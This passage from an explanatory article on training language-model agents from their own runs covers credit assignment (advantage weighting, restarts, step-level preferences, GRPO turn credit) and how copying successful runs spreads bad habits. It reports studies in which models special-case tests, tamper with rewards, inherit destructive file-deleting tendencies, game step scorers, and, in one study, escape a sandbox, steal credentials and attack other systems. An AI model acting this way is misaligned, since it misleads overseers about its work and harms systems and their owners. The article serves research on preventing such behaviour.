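Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on these runs and then trained them with reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding them for passing the test. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and did so over 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Neither learned to cheat with reinforcement learning alone. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated even with the fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Copying the runs seems to have given the susceptible models a small initial probability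 of cheating, which reinforcement learning then increased.

The habit also took a different form on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where some solutions simply contained the answers to the visible tests. Of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests, a judge model flagged 3% as this kind of cheat before training and 38% after both stages.

After Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated during reinforcement learning, and its true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any version tested. But they could identify every cheat exactly, which is rarely possible in larger tasks. Two of the eight models also discovered cheats during reinforcement learning without seeing any examples, so clean training data would probably not have prevented this.

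Some models generalise more than others from the exploits they copy. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds of exploit in about 25% of cases without being asked to look for them. Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%, although both models found about 35% of the exploits when asked.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) tested repeated copying more directly, using expert iteration on a series of tasks that a model could game in increasingly serious ways. When the model could learn from earlier attempts within the same conversation, it went on to tamper with its own reward function in two of three training runs, though rarely. It never did so in the three runs where it had a single attempt at a time, but two of those runs ended early because the model had not learned to game the earlier tasks.

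### Honest solutions that teach cheating

Deleting every run that cheats may not be enough if the remaining runs contain reasoning about how to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with a list of tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one. They prompted the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it special-cased the wrong test 28% of the time.

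The researchers made ten attempts at each problem and used a judge model to select honest solutions. They checked many of these by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 solutions, but left the instruction to special-case out of the training prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they kept the instruction in, cheating fell.

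Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the model's written reasoning. In 32% of the honest solutions, the reasoning included a stated intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it included a comment that a test was wrong. Fine-tuning made this kind of reasoning more likely, even though the final programs were honest.

Suppose, for example, that the instruction makes the model plan around the tests in half of its attempts, and that it cheats in half of those. Deleting the cheats leaves 75 honest solutions out of 100, and a third of them contain such a plan. Before training, the model without the instruction planned this way in 4% of its attempts and cheated in 2%. If it learns to plan this way as often as the honest solutions do, but still cheats after half of its plans, it will cheat in about 17% of its attempts. The effect requires an imperfect fit, because a model that copied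 the honest solutions exactly would also learn never to cheat after such a plan.

The improvement theorem does not rule this out, because the solutions came from a model with a different prompt, which is in effect a different policy. Developers sometimes change the prompt this way on purpose. One commenter on the post noted that this is an established method for making a model behave as if it had a detailed prompt.

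Other commenters questioned the explanation. One suggested that deleting cheats mostly removes problems that are easy to cheat on, so the model sees reasoning about cheating only where it does not lead to a cheat. Azarbal replied that, with ten attempts per problem, the researchers could often find an honest solution even to problems that invited cheating. Several people asked for a version trained on the programs without the reasoning. The researchers had not tried this, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

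The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In every model, though, leaving out the instruction produced more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

### Habits that leave no visible trace

A reader could at least find the suspicious reasoning in those solutions, but in *subliminal learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model picks up a habit from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of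 the remaining lists. The student often came to prefer the teacher's animal.

The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its preferences, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. The effect was weaker when the LoRA addition was much smaller or larger, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original study had found its most consistent results.

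Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in tool-using agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They tested this student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a reversible action. In a second test, the agent could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

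| Model | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something in the simulated system |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The second and third rows show that fine-tuning on short plans can by itself make an agent act hastily. The teacher's particular habit explains most of the remaining difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain because the student's rate in the first test was 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% across three training runs. When the task explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always obeyed.

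A second model that checked the filtered plans for hints of destruction removed only one of 1,200, and the students' average rate did not fall. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filtering itself may pass on the habit. In the three training runs, the filter left plans for only 22, 38 and 52 of the 60 original prompts, so a student might learn something from which tasks remain, even if every plan is harmless. However, larger models also picked up the habit when the filter kept most of their data, so the effect does not require heavy filtering.

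Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection. Dang and colleagues also gave the teacher its habit on purpose. But their filter searched specifically for deletion, whereas an ordinary success filter would only check whether the task was complete.

Searching the model instead of its training data may work better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how several unrelated datasets from one teacher change a student's parameters. The teacher's hidden habit causes a similar change each time, while the tasks' effects vary. Removing the shared change suppressed the students' inherited animal preferences with almost no loss of performance, and the researchers did not need to know the preference beforehand.

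### What laboratories have reported

OpenAI has described a case in which copying helped spread an unwanted but harmless habit. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The model then used these words more often, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that some of its outputs became fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. The developers found many examples of these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls and ogres. They retired the personality and removed the reward signal. Both reinforcement learning and copying contributed, so the case does not show what copying would have done alone.

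The evidence on serious misconduct comes from reinforcement learning, which, like cloning, reinforces whatever passes the check. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on coding tasks with known loopholes. The researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four learned to use them anyway under most training settings, because the reward depended on passing the tests and not on following the instruction. Some models also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations, for example by framing a colleague, but this was inconsistent, and the largest model changed little.

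Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found more severe effects in a larger model. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent real incidents, though Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its own assessment of such behaviour.

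The model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, which made its misconduct hard to detect. A developer using such a model as a teacher might see a high pass rate and few warning signs, then train a student on whatever the model had done to pass.

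## Giving each step its own credit

Cloning gives every action in a successful run a weight of 1. The natural remedy is to weight each action by its advantage, which is how much it raised or lowered the chance of success. In the booking example, selecting the wrong day would get a weight of −0.3 and correcting it would get +0.4. Opening the baggage rules would get 0, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

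Advantages don't help against reward hacking, because they measure an action's effect on the success check. For the coding agent whose honest repairs pass 40% of the time and whose special-cased programs pass 90% of the time, special-casing the tests has an advantage of +0.45 at the start of training.

### What advantage weighting changes

The new loss is the cloning loss with each term multiplied by an advantage, and it can include failed runs as well as successful ones:

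$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

For the first training step on fresh runs, this loss pushes the model in the same average direction as cloning. Among all runs that take action $a$ in situation $s$, the average outcome is $Q(s,a)$, so replacing the outcome label with $Q$ doesn't change the average gradient. Subtracting the baseline $V(s)$ doesn't change it either.

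Weighting each step by its advantage makes the gradient less noisy. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) studies how routine turns add variance to the gradient without adding expected signal. Suppose only two steps in a 50-step run affect the outcome and every step contributes equally to the noise. Then 96% of the noise comes from the other 48 steps, and advantage weighting removes it by giving those steps a weight of zero.

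This matters most when data is scarce, because an advantage of −0.3 discourages selecting the wrong day even if no other run reached that situation. But the developer first has to work out the advantage.

### Estimating an advantage by restarting

One way to credit each step is to restart the run several times from each point, let the current policy finish the task, and count the successes. The success rate at a point estimates its value, and the change in that rate across an action estimates the action's advantage. The table shows what a developer might find with ten restarts from each point of the booking run.

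| Action | Successes from just before | Successes from just after | Estimated advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Open the baggage rules | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Select the flight on 15 May | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Go back and select 14 May | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Enter the details correctly | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
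| Pay | 10 of 10 | (run succeeded) | 0 | 0 |

The estimates correctly identify the mistake and the repair, but by chance they also give some credit to the baggage detour. If the true success rates before and after an action are $p$ and $q$, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ restarts at each point is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For the baggage detour this is 0.20, twice the size of the estimate itself.

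The method is this simple only because the website responds predictably. If the environment responds randomly, restarting after its response gives the action credit for a lucky response. The developer can avoid this by restarting before the action and repeating it each time.

### What restarts cost

The six-step run needed 60 extra attempts, some of them short. Agent runs are often much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a coding set-up in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Restarting eight times after every turn would take about 34 million tokens for a single run of that length, assuming each restart covers half a run on average.

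Estimating a small advantage takes far more restarts. The coding agent described earlier repairs 95% of its edits to the wrong file. Its success rate is 59.1% before the choice and 57% after the wrong edit, so the edit has an advantage of −0.021. The developer would need about 4,400 restarts from each point to get a standard error half that size. Training averages over many runs, so each estimate can be much rougher, but a mistake that the agent nearly always repairs still produces a very weak signal. If the agent always repairs it, the signal is zero regardless of the number of restarts.

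A restart must also restore everything that affects what happens next. Zhang points out that giving a model the earlier text does not restore the files, web session or other hidden state behind it. He also proves that a text log alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a warning light is on half the time, and an operator who can see it always clicks "Retry" when it is on and "Continue" when it is off. Every attempt succeeds, and the log does not record the light. "Retry" might work in both conditions while "Continue" works only when the light is off, or "Continue" might work in both while "Retry" works only when the light is on. The log would be identical either way, so no analysis of it could show which button is better.

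On very hard problems, restarting from different steps may not show which step was wrong, because the model nearly always fails wherever it starts. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model succeeded 0.071% of the time when it continued from just after its first wrong step, and 0.073% of the time when it continued from just before that step. By this measure the wrong step had almost no effect, because the model usually went wrong again without it.

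Yang and colleagues therefore had the model compare its failed solution with a reference solution, find the first error and write a better step. Continuing from the new step raised the success rate to 1.56%. They then fine-tuned the model on these corrections, which avoids the computation needed to restart from every step. The method requires a reference solution and corrects only failed attempts, so it does not find poor steps in successful ones.

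### Preferences between single steps

Setlur and colleagues used restarts to build a different kind of training data for maths. Their method relies on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. For each pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi(y^-)}\right)$$

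where $\pi$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the original. The loss falls as the trained model becomes more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one.

The usual way to build pairs is to match a whole correct solution with a whole incorrect one. In these experiments, that did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. Tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent the model from getting worse, though choosing pairs whose texts differed as much as possible helped a little. If a failed solution has nine sound steps and one wrong one, training on such a pair discourages all ten. It also encourages every step of the correct solution, including any wrong or irrelevant steps.

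The per-step method cuts the failed solution short:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the developer keeps eight that end in a wrong answer.
2. The model restarts from each step of a failed solution to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer.
3. The developer finds the first step at which this chance reaches its lowest value and discards everything after it.
4. The shortened solution becomes the rejected text, and a correct solution to the same problem becomes the preferred one.

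A fuller version also finds the first step in a correct solution that has a low chance of success, and adds the text up to that step as another rejected example, which targets poor steps in successful runs. This version reduced the error rate on MATH at every training set size tested.

Setlur and colleagues measured the benefit by how much data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same accuracy. Adding per-step preferences was equivalent to using about eight times as much data, compared with twice as much for copying the model's own correct solutions. These figures count the problems and solutions generated by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not the computation used for restarts. The method also partly repaired the model trained on deliberately inserted wrong steps, raising its accuracy by more than six percentage points.

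In step 2, each restart allows up to five attempts and counts as a success if any of them is right. This makes the estimates less noisy but hides mistakes that the model can often repair. With five attempts, the booking agent's chance of success would be 99.8% before it selects the wrong day and 92.2% afterwards, a drop of less than eight points instead of 30.

### The link to advantage weighting

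Setlur and colleagues proved that a stricter version of this method is equivalent to learning from advantages. In the theorem, both texts in a pair share the same beginning and differ only in the next step. The rejected step comes from the original model, and the chance of choosing a given step as the preferred one depends on how far its advantage exceeds that of the rejected step, through the logistic function. Training on such pairs then leads to the policy

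$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Cloning the original model's own runs with a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$ on each step would lead to the same policy. The main experiments only approximate the theorem, since their preferred text is a separate correct solution that need not share any steps with the rejected one.

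Exact copying multiplies an action's probability by $Q/V$, which equals $1+A/V$. Both rules therefore favour actions with higher advantages, but the exponential rule does so much more strongly when $\beta$ is small. For the three file servers that deliver 20%, 60% and 90% of the time, one exponential update with $\beta=0.1$ gives server C 95.2% of the choices and raises the success rate from 56.7% to 88.5%. One round of exact copying gives server C 52.9% of the choices and raises the success rate to 71.2%. Server B's share falls immediately to 4.7% under the exponential rule, whereas it rises at first under exact copying.

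The larger update depends on good estimates. If the developer tests each server ten times, there is a 2.6% chance that server B does better than server C, in which case the agent would strongly favour the wrong one. Setlur and colleagues show in a related theorem that the guaranteed improvement over the original model grows with the average of $\beta\log Z$, summed over the steps, and shrinks when the estimates overstate the advantages. For the servers, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.228, and the actual gain is 0.318.

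Overestimates can also reinforce themselves. Suppose the model adds a pointless sum to its solution and still gets the right answer on the training problems. Restarts from that step then give it a high estimated value, so training makes it more common. Setlur and colleagues warn that this could become a downward spiral.

They tested a related problem with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write down the path to a given end. Only the first move is hard, because the model can copy the rest from the puzzle. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to memorise first moves for the training puzzles. Per-step training that began early in fine-tuning quickly improved the model's results on new puzzles, but it gave no benefit when it began after the model had memorised the answers. By then, restarts nearly always succeeded, so they no longer identified the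 first move as important.

### Why comparing runs is only a partial remedy

GRPO avoids restarts by comparing several attempts at the same task. Its simplest form gives every token in a run the same credit, which is the run's outcome minus the group's average. If three of eight attempts succeed, every token in the successful runs gets +0.625 and every token in the failed ones gets −0.375.

Failed runs offset the credit that poor actions receive in successful runs. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts from the list of flights, 700 succeeded, and the 250 that selected the wrong day included 100 successes and 150 failures. The 100 successes, which are the only wrong-day attempts cloning would have counted, contribute $100\times0.3=30$ to the credit for selecting the wrong day. The failures contribute $150\times(-0.7)=-105$. The total is −75, or −0.3 for each of the 250 attempts, which equals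 the action's advantage.

This correction is unreliable in a small group. A group of eight would contain about two runs with the wrong day, and 16% of the time both would succeed. GRPO would then reinforce the wrong day, with no failed wrong-day run to offset it. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives an error the same credit as the repair that follows it.

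When all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every step gets zero credit. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed 96.5% of its attempts at agent tasks early in training, which left 85.6% of the groups with no successes.

### Credit for each turn of an agent's run

Several methods published in 2026 keep GRPO's comparison of whole runs and add a separate credit for each turn. They differ in where that credit comes from.

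Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, use the other runs in the group to set a baseline for each turn. Their method measures how similar the wording of the agent's situation is to that of situations in the other runs. It averages the runs' later results, giving more weight to similar situations, and subtracts this average from the run's own result. This needs no restarts and added only about 1% to the training time.

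The subtraction gives more credit to a success from a difficult position, but it does not identify the poor actions in a successful run. In the booking example, with exact averages and no discount, selecting the wrong day would get $1-0.7=+0.3$, which is less than the $1-0.4=+0.6$ for correcting it but still positive. Fang and colleagues also discount the result by 5% for each remaining step, which slightly lowers the credit for detours.

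Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, restart the agent from only two points in a run. A judge model compares a successful run with failed ones and selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the different outcomes. The agent then restarts eight times each from just before and just after those turns. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the difference becomes extra credit for those turns.

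The judge only chooses which turn to examine, so a poor choice wastes restarts but doesn't directly determine credit. However, the method ignores any decrease. If the judge picked the turn where the agent selected the wrong day, the restarts would probably reveal the harm, but training would still give that turn the full credit of a successful run.

Keeping only increases also makes the credit too high on average. When a turn has no effect and the success rate is 50%, eight restarts at each point show an increase about 40% of the time by chance. Such turns get about 0.10 extra credit on average, counting those that get none.

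Zhang, Chen and colleagues use checklists instead. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task, covering useful information the agent might find, steps it must complete and invalid actions. During training, each turn gains or loses credit depending on which items it matches.

All three methods used ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, the simulated shop. The table gives success rates.

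| Source and model | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, turn credit | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3% | 90.6% | 52.2% | 67.1% |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 94.5% | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.9% | 92.0% | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 83.8% |
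| Jung and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B | 84.1% | 90.8% | 42.5% | 47.7% |
| Jung and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8% | 98.3% | 45.7% | 47.9% |

Giving each turn its own credit helped in every comparison, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GRPO scored 52.2% in one set of experiments and 71.4% in another. That 19-point difference is larger than any of the WebShop gains, so a weak GRPO baseline could explain much of the apparent advantage.

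Jung and colleagues provide the best evidence that the credit itself matters. Giving GRPO as many extra attempts as their method used for restarts did not improve its average score. Choosing the turns at random instead of with a judge removed most of the benefit on question-answering tasks and lowered the larger model's WebShop score to 42.4%, below that of ordinary GRPO. Their method generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, but each training step took about 60% longer on the question-answering tasks.

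*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases each turn's credit on a judge model's assessment. The judge reads the turn, its result and up to five earlier turns, and assesses whether the turn respects the task's requirements, uses what the agent has already learned, and makes progress. Fixed rules convert these assessments into a number. In one example, an agent had to remove a song from every playlist. It deleted the song from one playlist but overlooked another playlist it had already seen. The deletion scored +0.5 for progress and the oversight −0.6, for a total of −0.1.

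This method can give negative credit to a turn in a successful run. It can also penalise conduct that the success check misses, because a turn that seriously breaches the task's requirements gets a credit of −0.9 or lower, however much progress it makes. Averaged over three sets of agent tasks, the method scored 50.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model, 4.1 points higher than GRPO, and 65.1 with a 9-billion-parameter model, 9.9 points higher.

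### When value estimates beat cloning

Estimating action values takes effort, and cloning sometimes works well enough without them. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares cloning with *offline reinforcement learning*, which estimates action values from stored runs. The paper concludes that the better choice depends partly on how many *critical states* a task has, which are situations where only a few actions are good enough.

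Imagine a robot crossing a large room to a narrow doorway. Almost any direction will do in the open room, but at the doorway a small error makes the robot hit the wall. Formally, a situation is non-critical if a large set of actions satisfies

$$\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-Q^*(s,a)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{H}$$

where $Q^*$ is an action's value if the agent acts perfectly afterwards, $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $H$ is roughly the length of a run. Even if the agent chose imperfectly from this set at every step, the total loss would be at most about $\varepsilon$.

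Learning with value estimates has an advantage over cloning when critical states are rare, averaging about one per run. In the open room, a learner with value estimates can quickly settle on any of the many good actions. A cloned policy is instead trained to reproduce the recorded mix of actions, including the occasional bad one. At the doorway, the two methods do about equally well. Kumar and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which the data covers every situation and action.

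The quality of the data matters too. Let $N$ be the amount of data and $|S|$ the number of situations. $C^*$ measures how well the data covers perfect behaviour and equals 1 when the data comes from a perfect agent. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from perfect performance is at most about

$$(C^*-1)H+\frac{|S|H}{N}\ \text{ for cloning,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}\ \text{ for value estimates.}$$

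The first term for cloning does not contain $N$, so more data of the same quality does not reduce it, and it doubles when runs are twice as long. A success filter can lower $C^*$ by removing bad runs, but it also lowers $N$. With perfect data the first term disappears, and Kumar and colleagues proved that no method can then do much better than cloning in the worst case.

The experiments are mostly consistent with the theory. On three simulated robot tasks, cloning expert runs succeeded 15% to 33% of the time. CQL, a method that estimates action values, succeeded 24% to 52% of the time when trained on the same runs, and 86% to 92% when trained on an equal number of noisier runs that included failures. But without careful tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Even tuned CQL did worse than cloning on a large maze with expert data, though neither method did well there.

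For language-model agents, the theory suggests that step credit is most useful in long tasks with a few decisive choices and imperfect training runs. However, the bounds treat each situation separately and give little information about how a neural network generalises between similar ones.

### Finding the decisive step

Methods that rely on a judge work only as well as the judge can find the steps that matter. In the question-answering experiments by Jung and colleagues, 28% to 42% of the turns the judges chose showed no improvement when the agent restarted. Some of those turns may have helped a little, since eight restarts can easily miss a small effect.

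In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can find the *decisive error* in a failed run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They used 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people had marked this error. Their own method first works out how the agents should have approached the task, then traces how errors passed from one step to another, and assesses whether correcting each suspected error would have changed the result.

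| Method | Short runs (up to 10 steps) | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 21.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, best result | 46.0% | 29.1% |

Even the best method missed the decisive step in more than half of the short runs and about 70% of the longer ones. Accepting answers within five steps of the correct one raised its best result on longer runs only to 53.4%. Rafi and colleagues explain that a step can look wrong only because it relies on an earlier mistake, and that some obvious errors don't affect the result. Newer models may do better, but a judge would still have to distinguish the mistake that caused a failure from the errors that followed from it.

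False alarms are a particular problem in successful runs, as the masking experiment on coding agents suggested. Suppose a 50-step run contains two harmful steps, and a judge catches 80% of harmful steps while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. On average it flags 1.6 harmful steps and 2.4 harmless ones, so 60% of the steps it penalises are harmless.

### Learning to please the scorer

An agent can also learn to satisfy the step scorer without getting better at the task. Jung and colleagues mention this risk when explaining why they do not use a judge's scores directly as credit. A mild case occurred in the experiments by Ding and colleagues, where the maths model learned to leave out uncertain steps.

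Agents that use tools have more ways to collect such rewards. Suppose a scorer gives 0.1 for each turn that shows relevant product information and 1 for buying the right product. An agent could then collect more reward by opening the same product page eleven times than by completing the purchase. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce this incentive by giving most of their turn credit only the first time a run meets each checklist item. They did not use this rule alone because that lowered success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%.

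Credit based on restarts is harder to exploit, because opening the page again does not raise the success rate.
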